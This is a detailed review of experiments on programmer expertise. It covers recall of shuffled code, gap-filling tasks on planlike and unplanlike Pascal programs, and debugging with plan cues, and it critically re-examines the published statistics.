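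Shneiderman had hoped for a stronger result and blamed repeated lines. The program contained many `CONTINUE` statements, which only mark a place that other instructions can refer to. People apparently scored well by writing these out instead of working through the program from the top. But if this had earned both groups the same number of extra lines, the students' lead on the shuffled program would have been 8.8 without it too. The repeated lines can explain the result only if the students gained more from them than the nonprogrammers did. The students may have, since someone who knows what `CONTINUE` is for will expect several, but Shneiderman gives no separate scores for different kinds of line.

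The longer study time is at least as likely an explanation. People had about 12 seconds per line, only slightly more than in the first experiment, but five times as long in total. In the first experiment, no group recalled more than 6.4 shuffled lines on average, and Shneiderman compared this with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items. In the replication, even the nonprogrammers recalled ten shuffled lines, so they must have stored some of them in long-term memory. The students also had time to work out what parts of the program did and where those parts belonged.

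The time limit for writing may also have affected the results. A student who wrote 25 correct lines in five minutes averaged one every 12 seconds, and some may have run out of time before writing down everything they remembered. This would have reduced their lead on the working program and made the share of it lost to shuffling look smaller.

The replication has the fairer comparison of materials, but the first experiment has more participants, each of whom studied both kinds of listing. Because the two experiments differ in program, length, study time and participants, neither 77% nor 25% can be used alone as the figure for programming.

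### McKeithen's six experts

McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, also showed the same program in working and shuffled order. The 31-line program was written in ALGOL W, a teaching language related to Pascal. The 53 participants were 24 beginners just starting a course in the language, 23 intermediates who had just finished one, and six experts who taught it and had each spent more than 2,000 hours programming.

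Half of each group saw each version. The researchers projected the program onto a screen for two minutes, gave people three minutes to write down what they remembered, and repeated this four more times with the same version. They counted lines that were word for word correct and in the right relative order. The shuffled lines kept their original indentation, which preserved a little of the program's structure.

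Experts recalled more of the working program than intermediates, who recalled more than beginners. The gap grew with repetition, whereas in the chess and Go experiments it was widest after the first look and then shrank. On the shuffled program, the three groups scored about the same, and the difference between experts and beginners was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because only three experts saw the shuffled program. Even on the working program, the other experts' lead over the beginners was barely significant (t = 2.4, where the 5% level required about 2.1). If scores varied as much on the shuffled program, a lead almost nine-tenths as large would not have been significant. The test was probably somewhat more sensitive than that, since low scores tend to vary less, but it could easily have missed an advantage of the size Shneiderman found.

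McKeithen and colleagues also report a significant interaction between skill and version, which is better evidence that shuffling hurts experts more than beginners, but they seem to have overstated how certain this result is. Their test has 188 degrees of freedom, whereas 53 people in six groups should give 47. This suggests that they compared differences between people with the variation between each person's trials, which is usually smaller.

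Their line-by-line results for the fifth trial are more informative. The next table lists some lines of the working program and the percentage of each group that recalled each one. There were three experts, so 67% means two of them.

| Line of the working program | Experts | Intermediates | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `BEGIN` | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| 10: `FOR I := 1 UNTIL TRIALS + 1 DO` | 100% | 83% | 0% |
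| 11: `FOR J := 1 UNTIL OBJECTS DO` | 100% | 92% | 17% |
| 12: `BEGIN READON (ORDERS (I,J));` | 67% | 67% | 17% |
| 22: `ORDERS (I,J) := ORDERS (I,PTR);` | 67% | 8% | 0% |
| 26: `FOR I := 1 UNTIL TRIALS DO` | 67% | 25% | 0% |

The percentages add up to about 18 recalled lines of the program for an average expert, 13 for an intermediate and seven for a beginner. Nearly everyone remembered the short first line. Lines 10 to 12 read a table of numbers in the usual way, with one loop inside another, a method both experts and intermediates knew. Only the experts recalled much of the later part, where the program swaps values and begins to print its results.

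On the shuffled program, people at all levels tended to recall the two lines that set up a string containing the alphabet, and some of the scattered `END`s. All three experts also recalled line 3 (`BEGIN PTR := 1;`), line 5 (the opening of a loop) and line 7 (a check that the number of objects was within range). Half of the beginners recalled line 3 and a third recalled line 5. Two experts, one of the 12 beginners and none of the intermediates recalled line 8, the start of an `IF` statement.

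McKeithen and colleagues describe lines 3, 5 and 7 as familiar parts of loops. If that is right, the experts were picking out fragments they knew, as chunk theory predicts. But these lines were also near the top of the page, where people are likely to start memorising. None of the experts recalled the equally ordinary loop openings on lines 19, 21 and 24, so familiarity may have helped but was clearly not enough on its own.

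The experts and beginners were also more alike in which lines they remembered when the program was shuffled. The correlation between the two groups' recall of particular lines was .47 on the shuffled program and .23 on the working one, because the experts remembered whole sections of the working program that the beginners missed.

### Shuffling lines and shuffling groups of lines

If experts store familiar groups of lines as chunks, moving whole groups should harm their recall less than moving single lines. Barfield tested this in 1986 with a 25-line program in BASIC, a simple language for beginners. He showed people the program in working order, with its lines in random order, or with its functional groups of lines intact but in random order. They had three minutes to study it and four to write it down.

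*Memory for the Random* (Gobet and Oliver, 2016) reviews this experiment along with several others. Barfield's sample of 221 people was unusually large, although only 26 were experts. The 42 nonprogrammers and the 80 novices, who had taken a single BASIC course, recalled about the same amount from all three versions. The 73 intermediates recalled more only when the program was in working order. The experts recalled as much with the groups shuffled as with the program intact. They recalled less when the lines were shuffled, but still more than the novices.

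Experts' recall didn't suffer when the groups were shuffled, which is hard to explain if they remember a program mainly through its overall plan, since the shuffling disrupted that plan. Remembering the program in chunks of a few lines would explain the result. But the experts might also have recognised the groups and worked out their proper order, which would take knowledge of how whole programs are organised.

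Guerin and Matthews (1990) criticised Barfield for measuring recall instead of comprehension, and for not including a version that shuffled lines within groups but kept the groups in place. Their experiment (also described by Gobet and Oliver) used a 116-line program in COBOL, a business programming language. The 52 novices had an average of half a year's programming experience, and the 52 experts had 4.7 years. Each participant studied one of four versions for ten minutes and then had eight minutes to recall it. Each line could earn up to three points, one each for getting most of it right, getting all of it right and putting it in the correct sequence.

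The experts scored higher than the novices on all four versions. Scores were highest for the intact program, then for shuffled groups, then for lines shuffled within groups, and lowest when both were shuffled. Moving whole groups lowered scores here, unlike in Barfield's experiment. This program was more than four times as long as Barfield's, so moving its groups broke more connections between them, and the scoring gave a point for sequence. In both experiments, breaking up the groups hurt performance more than moving them.

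Bateson, Alexander and Murphy (1987) likewise found that experts still did better than novices on shuffled code. Each of the 50 participants studied one normal and one shuffled FORTRAN program, for three minutes apiece. The researchers counted anyone who had taken more than three programming courses as an expert and everyone else as a novice, so the experts kept their lead despite not being very far ahead in experience.

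Barfield returned to the question in 1997 with a copying task like the one Chase and Simon had used for chess. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of program comprehension studies summarises his study. Experts and novices copied lines of code that stayed in view, while Barfield recorded their glances and the time between them. He concluded that experts took in larger chunks. He also speculated that they stored the plan or algorithm first and the variable names afterwards. This would explain why some of Détienne's programmers recalled a counter correctly but gave it the wrong name.

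Gobet and Oliver tried to reproduce the advantage that experts keep on shuffled programs, using CHREST, the program that had simulated chess players. They trained a "novice" version on one FORTRAN program and an "expert" version on 88, and gave both new programs to recall. They switched off templates, so the versions differed only in the sequences of symbols they had learned. The expert version still recalled more of the scrambled programs, as human experts do. Familiar sequences are therefore enough, in principle, to produce some advantage on shuffled code.

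The simulation did not reproduce the differences people show between kinds of shuffling. Gobet and Oliver concluded that the model would also need to process the meaning of the code. That seems right, because a model that stores only familiar sequences cannot identify two distant lines as parts of the same calculation.

### Adelson's experts reassemble the code

In a 1981 experiment, Beth Adelson went further and showed people only one line at a time. She presented 16 lines from three short programs in the language PPL in random order, for 20 seconds each. People then had eight minutes to recall as many lines as they could. She repeated this nine times, in a new random order each time. The five novices were undergraduates who had completed a course in PPL, and the five experts were lecturers who taught it. Neither group knew beforehand how the lines were organised.

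The two published accounts disagree about the outcome. *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers* (Adelson, 1981), a short conference report, states that the novices recalled significantly more than the experts and had larger chunks. According to Gobet and Oliver's summary, the journal article of the same year reports that the experts recalled more and had larger chunks, averaging 3.5 items against 2.4 for the novices.

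The journal article's version is the one to accept. Later in the conference report, Adelson writes that every expert recalled all the lines of all three programs, in the order in which a computer would run them, so the novices can't have recalled more. Adelson probably swapped the names of the two groups in the earlier sentence.

The groups also organised the lines differently. The novices recalled lines of the same grammatical type together, such as assignments or loops, while the experts regrouped the lines into the three original programs. Adelson didn't test recall with the lines in working order, so her experiment can't show how much of the experts' advantage was lost, but it does show that experts can keep an advantage when the lines are shuffled.

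She attributed the difference from Chase and Simon's chess results to her choice of lines, which came from three complete programs instead of 16 different ones. This is a good explanation. More generally, a shuffled line of code, unlike a chess piece on a random square, often keeps clues to its original position, because it contains names and labels that also appear elsewhere. In Shneiderman's working program, the line that adds 1 to `NSMALL` belongs with the line that sets `NSMALL` to 0, and `GO TO 5` refers to the line labelled 5. A programmer with enough time can use these clues to rebuild the program.

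If that is what experts do, shuffling should hurt them less when they study the code for longer. Shneiderman's results fit this, with a loss of 77% after three minutes and 25% after 15. Adelson's experts saw each line for a total of three minutes. McKeithen's results fit less well, because her experts had ten minutes over the five trials and showed no clear advantage on the shuffled program, but with only three people, this is weak evidence.

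An expert who remembered a shuffled program by mentally sorting it could also lose marks for writing it down sorted, because Shneiderman and McKeithen gave full credit only for lines in the order shown. Shneiderman had expected that people who saw the working program first might spend their time organising the shuffled one instead of memorising it, and he found that the order of the two tests affected the scores. His and McKeithen's figures for shuffled code may therefore understate what the experts knew about it.

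In her Leiden University thesis, *What's in a chunk?*, Nicole de Groot repeated McKeithen's recall test online with Java code. She noticed that some people who had seen the shuffled version wrote parts of it back in a more sensible order. Her experiment can't show whether the older results hold for modern programmers. Her 67 participants were unsupervised and included only four novices, and a software fault meant that she had to infer from some of the answers which version the person had seen. Expertise made no significant difference even on the normal code, so experts had no reliable advantage that shuffling could reduce.

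### How close experts come to novices

In Shneiderman's first experiment, experts' recall of shuffled code fell to roughly the level of novices, as researchers sometimes describe it. Graduate students and faculty recalled 6.4 lines of the shuffled program, while people who knew no FORTRAN recalled 7.1 lines of the working one. In the replication, experts' recall stayed well above that level. Experienced students recalled 18.9 lines of the shuffled program, while nonprogrammers recalled only 13.1 lines of the working one.

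It is therefore fair to call experts "near-novice" when they have about three minutes to memorise a single page of shuffled lines and must reproduce them in the order shown. Even then, Shneiderman's top group recalled about 40% more than people who had just finished a first course, and Barfield's and Bateson's experts also kept a lead after three minutes. There is little evidence beyond McKeithen's three experts that the description fits when experts study for longer. Guerin and Matthews's experts, who had ten minutes, outscored novices on every shuffled version of the program.

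## Working programs that break convention

Shuffling a program's lines makes it look strange but also stops it from working, so shuffled code can't show the effect of breaking convention alone. In the early 1980s, Elliot Soloway, Kate Ehrlich and their colleagues at Yale University instead wrote pairs of programs, one more conventional than the other, removed a line from each, and asked people to supply it. The effect depended heavily on the program. For one that calculates an average, the proportion of right answers fell from 79% to 7% when the program broke convention. For one that prints square roots, advanced programmers gave much the same answers to both versions but took longer on the unconventional one.

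### Plans and rules of discourse

In Soloway and Ehrlich's theory, some plans describe a variable's role. `Sum := Sum + Num` and `Count := Count + 1` both give a variable a new value, but programmers treat them differently because one keeps a total and the other counts. Other plans organise the steps of a calculation. A running-total loop repeatedly reads a number and adds it to a total. A skip guard tests for a value that would spoil the calculation and skips the main steps if it finds one.

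Plans also differ in how general they are. Détienne describes three more specific forms of the running-total loop, which end when the total reaches a limit, when the count reaches a limit, or when a particular number is read in. The techniques of a particular language are more specific still. For example, Pascal's `FOR` loop suits the case where the count ends the loop. A programmer who changes languages can keep the general plans but has to learn new techniques for carrying them out.

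A program can break the rules of discourse, the conventions for combining plans, and still run correctly. The rules matter because readers draw conclusions from them. One rule is that a variable's name should reflect its function. Suppose a program stores the smallest of a series of numbers in a variable called `Max`. It has to start `Max` at a very high value and replace it whenever it finds a smaller number. A reader who trusts the name will expect a low starting value and a test for whether each new number is larger. If the comparison is missing, that reader will probably fill it in the wrong way round.

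Another rule is to include only necessary code. If a program checks whether a number is negative, an experienced reader concludes that negative numbers can occur. A third rule is that a variable that gets its first value by assignment should also be changed by assignment, so readers don't expect the program to read in a new value from the user later.

### Two ways to make a program unplanlike

Soloway and colleagues describe two ways to make a working program less planlike. The programmer can combine plans that are less typical for the job, or change a typical plan in an untypical way, usually so that it does "double duty". They illustrate both with three programs for the averaging problem, in which the number 99999 marks the end of the input.

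The most typical program uses a `WHILE` loop, which tests its condition before each pass. The program sets the total and the count to zero and reads the first number before the loop begins. If that number is 99999, the end marker, the loop never runs. Otherwise the loop adds the number to the total, increases the count, reads the next number and returns to the test. The program therefore never includes the end marker in the total or the count.

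The second program uses a `REPEAT` loop, which tests only at the end of each pass, so the end marker enters the loop and the program needs a skip guard to keep it out of the total and the count. Loops and skip guards are both common, but combining them is less typical when the loop stops at a marker. The starting values are still zero.

The third program, shown near the start of the report, has no guard. Its starting values, −99999 and −1, also cancel out the end marker. A reader can't make sense of the −1 from that line alone, because the reason for it is at the other end of the loop. Letovsky and Soloway later described how hard programs are to understand when the parts of one plan are scattered like this.

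The experiment compared the second and third programs, so even its "planlike" version was not the most typical one. Without the declarations and the final line that prints the result, the planlike version was:

```
Sum := 0;
Count := 0;
REPEAT
   Read(Num);
   IF Num <> 99999 THEN
   BEGIN
      Sum := Sum + Num;
      Count := Count + 1
   END
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count
```

The symbol `<>` means "is not equal to". The table follows this version and the unplanlike one through the inputs 10, 20 and 99999.

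| After reading | Planlike `Sum` | Planlike `Count` | Unplanlike `Sum` | Unplanlike `Count` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | −99,999 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | −99,989 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 2 | −99,969 | 1 |
| 99999 | 30 | 2 | 30 | 2 |

Both programs divide 30 by 2 and get 15. In the planlike version, `Sum` and `Count` hold the true total and count at every step. In the unplanlike version they are wrong until the last step, so someone who checks the program partway through will think it has a bug.

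### How students completed the averaging program

Soloway and colleagues removed the line that gives `Count` its starting value and showed one of the two versions to each of 91 programmers, who had all finished at least two semesters of programming. The table shows how many supplied the right line.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Proportion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planlike (right answer 0) | 37 | 10 | 79% |
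| Unplanlike (right answer −1) | 3 | 41 | 7% |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the version made no difference, is 47.7, and chance alone would produce a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand times. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reports more right answers on the unplanlike program. The counts in the table reproduce the published chi-square exactly, and the rest of the paper argues the opposite of that sentence.

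The unplanlike program was three lines shorter and had fewer nested structures. It also scored lower on Maurice Halstead's measure of complexity, which depends on the number of symbols in a program. By all these measures, it should have been the easier of the two. One pair of programs can't discredit the measures in general, but it shows that a shorter program can be much harder to complete correctly.

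Soloway and colleagues also timed the participants. Correct completions took 2.26 minutes on average for the planlike program and 3.98 for the unplanlike one. The researchers concluded that experienced programmers need longer to understand an unplanlike program correctly. This is plausible, but the 3.98-minute average comes from only three people.

The 41 people who got the unplanlike program wrong provide better evidence. They took 2.42 minutes on average, hardly longer than the people who got the planlike program right. Most of them apparently didn't realise the program needed extra thought, although the line directly above the gap set a total to −99999. The published figures don't break down the wrong answers, but an experienced reader relying on the usual counter plan would have written 0.

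No beginners took part, so the experiment doesn't measure an expert advantage or how much of it was lost. It does set a limit. Since the advanced students scored 7% on the unplanlike program, they couldn't have led any group of beginners by more than seven percentage points. If beginners had scored 50% on the planlike version, the advanced students' lead there would have been 29 points, and the share of it lost would have been at least

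1 − (7 ÷ 29) = 0.76.

If beginners had scored 20% on the planlike program, the share lost would have been at least 0.88. This limit is much less informative if beginners do nearly as well as advanced students on that program. If they had scored 70%, the share lost could have been as small as 0.22. Beginners may well score fairly high on it, because an introductory course teaches people to start a counter at zero.

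### A program with two conflicting conventions

Beginners did take part in an earlier experiment that Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, published in 1982. The program prints ten square roots, and the missing line is the one that gives `N` a new value on each pass through the loop:

```
N := 0;
FOR I := 1 TO 10 DO
BEGIN
   (missing line)
   IF N < 0 THEN N := -N;
   Writeln(Sqrt(N))
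END
```

Only one version included the first line. Without it, the best clue to the missing line is the test for negative numbers. That test is useful only if `N` can be negative, which is possible if the program reads `N` from the user but not if it counts upwards. A reader who expects programs to contain only necessary code should therefore answer `Read(N)`.

Adding `N := 0` at the top suggests that the program will change `N` by assignment, for example with `N := N + 1`. But completing the program that way would make the test for negative numbers pointless, while completing it with `Read(N)` would make the new first line pointless.

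Soloway and Ehrlich predicted that experienced programmers would still choose `Read(N)`, because protecting a calculation from bad input usually matters more than avoiding a redundant starting value. They expected the starting value to influence novices more, because it is a simpler and more familiar clue. The results matched both predictions. Novices chose `Read(N)` significantly less often when the conflict was present (chi-square = 5.20, p < .05), while the more experienced programmers chose it about as often with the conflict as without it (chi-square below 1).

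The novices took about the same time to respond to both versions. The advanced programmers were faster than the novices when there was no conflict, but significantly slower than the novices when there was one. Soloway and Ehrlich think that only the advanced programmers noticed the conflict, and that resolving it took time.

How much of their advantage the experts lost therefore depends on the measure. They went from being faster than the novices to being slower, but they improved relative to the novices at choosing the answer that Soloway and Ehrlich considered best, because only the novices changed their answers.

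However, the "best" answer here is best only by convention. With `N := N + 1`, the program prints the square roots of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, which is a reasonable task. A novice who gives that answer has written a working program with one unnecessary test. In the averaging program, by contrast, the conventional answer makes the result wrong.

### Whether experts fall to the level of novices

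Soloway and Ehrlich reported two further studies in their 1984 paper and concluded that the results supported both parts of the theory. In the gap-filling study, as Détienne summarises it, novices and experts completed planlike and unplanlike programs, again without being told what the programs were for. Experts did better than novices overall, and people did better on the planlike versions. The difference between versions was larger for experts than for novices, as the theory predicts.

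These findings show that the experts' lead shrank, but not that it disappeared. Suppose the experts' scores fell from 90% to 60% while the novices' fell from 60% to 50%. The experts' lead would shrink from 30 points to 10, so the share of the advantage lost would be 0.67. If the experts' scores had fallen to 50% instead, the lead would be gone and the share would be 1. In both cases the experts would have done better overall and lost more than the novices, which fits the pattern Détienne describes.

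The two earlier experiments suggest that no single figure would describe unconventional programs. On the averaging program, the advanced students scored so low that any group of beginners would have scored close to them or higher. They probably also did worse than beginners would have done on the planlike version, unless almost all the beginners had failed to start a counter at zero. On the square-root program, the more experienced group's answers hardly changed. Experts' average score over several programs could therefore be close to novices' even if the experts failed badly on some programs and did well on others.

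The kind of convention a program breaks may explain the difference. In the square-root program, both conflicting clues are within a few lines of the gap, and an experienced reader can weigh them against each other. In the averaging program, the starting value of the total looks odd, but the reader has to follow the loop to its last pass to work out the correct count. If so, experts would lose most where the usual answer comes to mind easily and only careful tracing shows that it is wrong. This explanation fits both experiments, but they also differ in their participants and scoring, so it remains a conjecture.

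### Whether unconventional programs are simply harder

Finding the −1 takes more reasoning than finding the 0, whatever the reader knows about conventions. In the planlike version, a reader can see `Count := Count + 1` and write `Count := 0` without studying the rest of the loop. In the unplanlike version, the reader has to notice that the loop counts the end marker and work out how to correct for it. Some of the drop from 79% to 7% could therefore come from this added difficulty rather than from the broken convention.

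People also overlook the end marker when they write their own programs. In *Cognitive Strategies and Looping Constructs*, Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich (1983) asked 280 students to write a program for the same averaging problem. About half used standard Pascal, and 52 of these students wrote a loop that read and processed each number in the same pass, as both versions in the gap-filling experiment do. Only five of the 52 wrote a correct program. A typical mistake was to include the end marker, 99999, in both the total and the count.

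That success rate is close to the 7% on the unplanlike program, even though nobody had shown these students an unconventional program. The comparison is rough, because half of the 52 were still taking their first programming course and none of them had the odd starting value of `Sum` as a hint. Still, it suggests that an end marker inside a loop causes trouble even in a conventional program.

The 1984 study found that unplanlike programs lowered experts' scores more than novices'. This comparison is meant to answer the objection that such programs are merely harder, since greater difficulty should lower novices' scores too. But a group that starts with higher scores can lose more points even when both groups lose the same proportion, so greater difficulty could also explain the result.

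The wrong answers are more useful evidence. According to Détienne, experts in the 1984 study tended to give the planlike answer even when the program was unplanlike. If they had only been confused, their mistakes would have varied more. Soloway and Ehrlich had reasoned in 1982 that people without plans would give wildly varying answers, and they observed that advanced programmers' answers were much more consistent than novices'.

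This argument is weaker for the averaging program, since two different mistakes lead to 0. One reader may write 0 out of habit, while another may follow the loop carefully but forget that it counts the end marker. The `Max` example separates these explanations better. Someone who carefully traces a program that starts `Max` at a very high value should realise that it finds the smallest number. If they still choose the comparison for finding the largest, the name has probably misled them.

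Experts don't always rely on the usual answer. In a 1988 study, Détienne and Soloway asked experts to think aloud while filling gaps in programs. When the experts wanted to check for unforeseen interactions between plans, they ran the program in their heads with actual numbers, whether or not the program was planlike. They typically did this with programs that compute an average. Détienne suggests they had learned from experience that a counter inside a loop can cause unexpected problems.

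This is hard to reconcile with the 41 failures out of 44, because running the unplanlike program on one or two numbers would have shown that −1 was needed. The most likely explanation is that the participants differed in skill. Students with two or three semesters of programming may know the counter plan well enough to rely on it but not have seen enough faulty counters to distrust it. If so, the drop to 7% is typical of intermediate programmers, and professionals might do considerably better. Détienne describes the experts' methods but not their scores, so this is only a guess.

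Widowski and Eyferth also found in 1986 that experts read ordinary programs mainly by relying on their expectations, but built up their understanding of unusual ones more from the code itself. An expert who realises that a program is unusual can therefore change method. The short response times on the unplanlike averaging program suggest that most of those students didn't change theirs.

### The conventions of one language

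All these experiments used Pascal. Soloway and colleagues decided what was typical from their experience of teaching it and from articles on good programming style, not from counts of what programmers wrote. Their ranking could therefore reflect how universities taught Pascal in the early 1980s rather than how programmers in general think.

The experiment in which students wrote their own averaging programs gives this objection some support. Soloway and colleagues first asked the students to describe a solution without using a programming language. Some descriptions were too vague to classify, but 80% of the rest read a number and dealt with it in the same step. The textbook `WHILE` loop deals with one number and then reads the next. Most students therefore chose the order used in the `REPEAT` program with the guard, rather than the order used in the `WHILE` program, which Soloway and colleagues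 ranked as most typical.

The students then wrote the program. Half used standard Pascal and half used a variant called Pascal L, whose only loop lets the program leave from the middle. This makes it easy to read a number, stop if it is 99999, and otherwise add it to the total. The results for the advanced students, who were taking third- and fourth-year courses, show how quickly a habit can change with the language:

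| Advanced students | Standard Pascal | Pascal L |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number and used it in the same pass | 5 | 24 |
| Used one number, then read the next | 18 | 2 |
| Order unclear | 3 | 0 |
| Wrote a correct program | 18 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

The Pascal L group had seen only a one-page description of the new loop, but nearly all of them used it in the way that suited it, and they made fewer mistakes than the students using a language they knew well. An experienced programmer can evidently drop the textbook arrangement of a loop within minutes when the language offers a better one.

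A defender of the theory can answer that the arrangement of a loop belongs to the lowest level of plans, where techniques depend on the language. Starting a total and a count at zero is a more general convention, which the model solutions in both languages follow. The unplanlike averaging program broke this convention, so its effect shouldn't depend much on Pascal. This reply is convincing for the averaging program, but it wouldn't apply to a result that depended only on choosing one kind of loop over another.

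Even the more general convention has exceptions. Soloway and colleagues reproduce one student's program that starts `Count` at −1, lets the loop count the end marker, and subtracts 99999 from the total afterwards. The student used half of the "unplanlike" solution without prompting from an experimenter.

Détienne noted that most studies of programmers' knowledge had used Pascal, with a few on Lisp, Basic and Prolog, and called for work on newer languages. The little evidence she cited suggests that the language affects what readers notice. In Pennington's 1987 study, COBOL programmers were better than FORTRAN programmers at answering questions about how data moved through a program, but found it harder to work out the order in which instructions ran. Gilmore and Green also found that the benefit of plans depended on the language.

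### Guessing the usual line

Soloway and colleagues asked participants for the line that, in their opinion, "most reasonably completes the program", without telling them the program's purpose. Someone who always wrote `Count := 0` without reading the loop would have scored 100% on the planlike version and 0% on the unplanlike one, which is fairly close to the actual scores of 79% and 7%. A right answer on the planlike program is therefore weak evidence that someone understood it, and the drop may exaggerate how much understanding was lost.

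Supporters of the theory could reply that filling in the usual line from memory is what they mean by using a plan. That is a good defence of the claim that experienced programmers know and use plans, but the same scores don't show that they can't understand unconventional code. Programmers who answer quickly from habit may be able to work out the right answer if they have a reason to look more closely.

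Readers may also have done worse because nothing told them the program's purpose. In a 1982 experiment by Norcio, which Détienne describes, people filled in missing lines more successfully when a comment came just before the group of lines containing the gap, provided the gap was at the start of the group. Indenting the program to show these groups also helped. A comment saying that the program should leave 99999 out of the average might have led more readers to ask how the unplanlike version did this.

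Programmers at work usually know what a program is for and can run it. If someone completed the unplanlike program with `Count := 0` and ran it on 10 and 20, it would report an average of 10 instead of 15.

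## Finding errors in unconventional code

Experience can make programmers better or worse at seeing what an unusual program does. In one experiment with short Python programs, people with more experience of the language were less likely to trust misleading function names, but more likely to misread a program whose last step ignored the steps just before it. Very few experiments on finding errors have varied both the reader's skill and the structure of the code, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage experts lose at this task when code breaks convention.

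The losses in recall and gap filling don't necessarily carry over to finding errors. Weiser found in the early 1980s that experienced programmers mentally pick out "slices" of a program when they debug it, according to the *Extended Online Appendix*. A slice is the set of lines, often far apart, that affect a particular value. Someone who traces a wrong total back through its slice has to understand those lines but not remember the rest of the program.

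In 1987 Boehm-Davis, Holt and Schultz varied both skill and structure, but they asked people to change programs rather than find errors in them. Each program was functional, object-oriented or a single block of in-line code. The structure affected the mental picture that novices formed of a program, but not the one that experts formed. All three structures were accepted ways to organise a program, so the study did not test code that breaks convention.

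### Plan cues in Pascal and BASIC

Gilmore and Green (1988) tested whether experienced programmers find more errors when the layout makes a program's plans easier to see. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, describes the experiment. Participants worked in either Pascal or BASIC. Some programs were indented to show control flow, the order in which instructions run. Others had a separate colour for each plan, so the line setting a counter to zero matched the line that increased it. The rest had both cues or neither.

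Gilmore and Green planted four types of error and predicted which cue would help with each.

| Type of error | Example | Cue that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A missing quotation mark | Neither |
| Control flow | A missing `BEGIN` | Indentation |
| Plan | Updating the wrong variable | Colour |
| Interaction | Setting starting values inside the main loop | Both together |

The Pascal programmers' results matched all four predictions, and the BASIC programmers' results matched none.

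The Pascal results are good evidence that experts use plans to debug as well as to fill gaps. They also show that the role of plans is limited, because colour helped only with errors that involved plans. Seeing what a counter is for doesn't help anyone notice a missing quotation mark. By the same reasoning, code that hides its plans should make plan errors harder for these experts to find but leave surface errors about as easy as before. Gilmore and Green didn't test this directly, because they varied the cues, not how conventional the programs were.

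Gilmore and Green explained the difference between the groups by the languages' role-expressiveness, their term for how easily a reader can see the purpose of each line. Pascal has many keywords that separate one group of lines from another. In BASIC, the same piece of code may set a starting value in one program and update a value in another. They therefore thought BASIC programmers relied less on plans and more on control flow.

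Davies's account leaves some doubt about whether indentation helped the BASIC programmers with control-flow errors. He reports that none of the predictions held for BASIC, which would include the prediction that indentation helps with these errors. But he later writes that control-flow cues affected the BASIC programmers much more than plan cues did.

### Training in program design

The groups also differed in education. The BASIC programmers were engineering students, and the Pascal programmers were computer science students who had probably learned to design a program before writing it. Davies suspected that this training, not the language, made plan cues useful.

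To test this, he recruited 72 students with at least 18 months' experience of BASIC. Half were computer science students who had taken a course in program design, which taught them to break a problem into parts but didn't explicitly teach plans. The other half studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had no design training. The students knew that each program contained two errors. Each program had colour, indentation or no cue. The students had 1.4 minutes to mark the errors on the screen and five minutes to correct them.

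Overall, the trained students found and corrected about 56% of the errors and the others about 54%. The trained students did better when colour marked the plans and when the errors were plan errors, but seem to have done worse on surface and control-flow errors as a result. BASIC programmers can therefore use plan cues, and two groups that are equally good at debugging overall can differ in which errors they find.

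Davies's printed example of a control-flow error doesn't change the program's answer, which raises a question about the control-flow scores. The original program is a BASIC version of the conventional averaging program, in which a `GOTO` skips the end marker by jumping to the test that closes the loop. His example of a plan error adds the count to the total instead of the new number, which plainly gives the wrong result. His control-flow error sends the `GOTO` to the first line after the loop, but the closing test would have ended the loop anyway. Jumping out of a loop like this is bad practice, so the change makes the program unconventional but not wrong. If other control-flow errors in the experiment were similar, students who ignored them weren't clearly mistaken.

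Davies's results also need some caution. The tests have 30 error degrees of freedom, although 72 people in six groups should give at least 66, and computer science students differ from finance students in more than their design training.

His next experiment dealt with that last problem by testing the same people twice. He followed 48 first-year students for five months. All took the same BASIC course, and half also took an optional design course. Before and after, each student studied a program for two minutes and then typed it from memory. Some saw a conventional program and others a version with the odd starting values of −1 and −99999.

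At first, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the conventional version helped them. After the courses, the design students recalled more of the lines that carried the program's plans, although both groups did equally well on a debugging test. This is better evidence that training matters, but the students chose the course themselves, and the experiment measured recall. Davies cites a 1990 study by Stone, Jordan and Wright in which training in structured programming did improve debugging.

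These results make "expert" a less useful label. Someone may program for years without gaining the knowledge needed to use plan cues. An experiment that defines experts by experience alone could therefore find a large effect of convention in one university department and almost none in another.

### Choosing between conventional and faulty code

Davies also ran one of the few experiments that varied skill, convention and correctness together. He compared 15 novices who had two months of Pascal, 15 intermediates who had finished a nine-month course, and 15 experts who taught the language or worked as programmers. They ranked three fragments by how well each completed a program.

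In one program, the gap came before a line that printed a variable called `Max`. The conventional fragment started `Max` at 0 and replaced it with any larger number. The second fragment, the working but misleadingly named version described earlier, found the smallest number. The third started `Max` at 0 and replaced it only when a number was equal to it. Davies writes that this third fragment would cause a runtime error, but it would run and always print 0.

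Novices showed no preference for conventional fragments, even over fragments that didn't work. Experts usually put the conventional fragment first. Intermediates did so as often as experts when the other fragments broke a plan, though they took longer, but less often when the other fragments broke a rule of discourse, such as the rule that a name should match its use.

Expertise clearly helped in this task, but the conventional fragment was always the right answer, so someone who picked the most familiar code would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that experts prefer conventional code to faulty code when they see both, but not whether they would notice the fault if they saw only the faulty version, as is usual in debugging.

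### False beacons

Code that looks familiar but does something unexpected is more dangerous for an expert. Experienced readers often recognise a program from a beacon, a line or pattern that suggests its purpose. For example, three lines that swap two entries in a list suggest that the program sorts the list. But a program that reverses a list also swaps entries, so a reader who stops at the swap may mistake it for a sort.

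Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, studied which parts of a program people use in this way. Their example was binary search, a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. In one experiment, 15 intermediate and 15 advanced programmers saw single lines of code and had to say which of three programs each line came from. On the binary search lines, the intermediate programmers were right 63% of the time and the advanced programmers 66%, but the advanced programmers were significantly faster.

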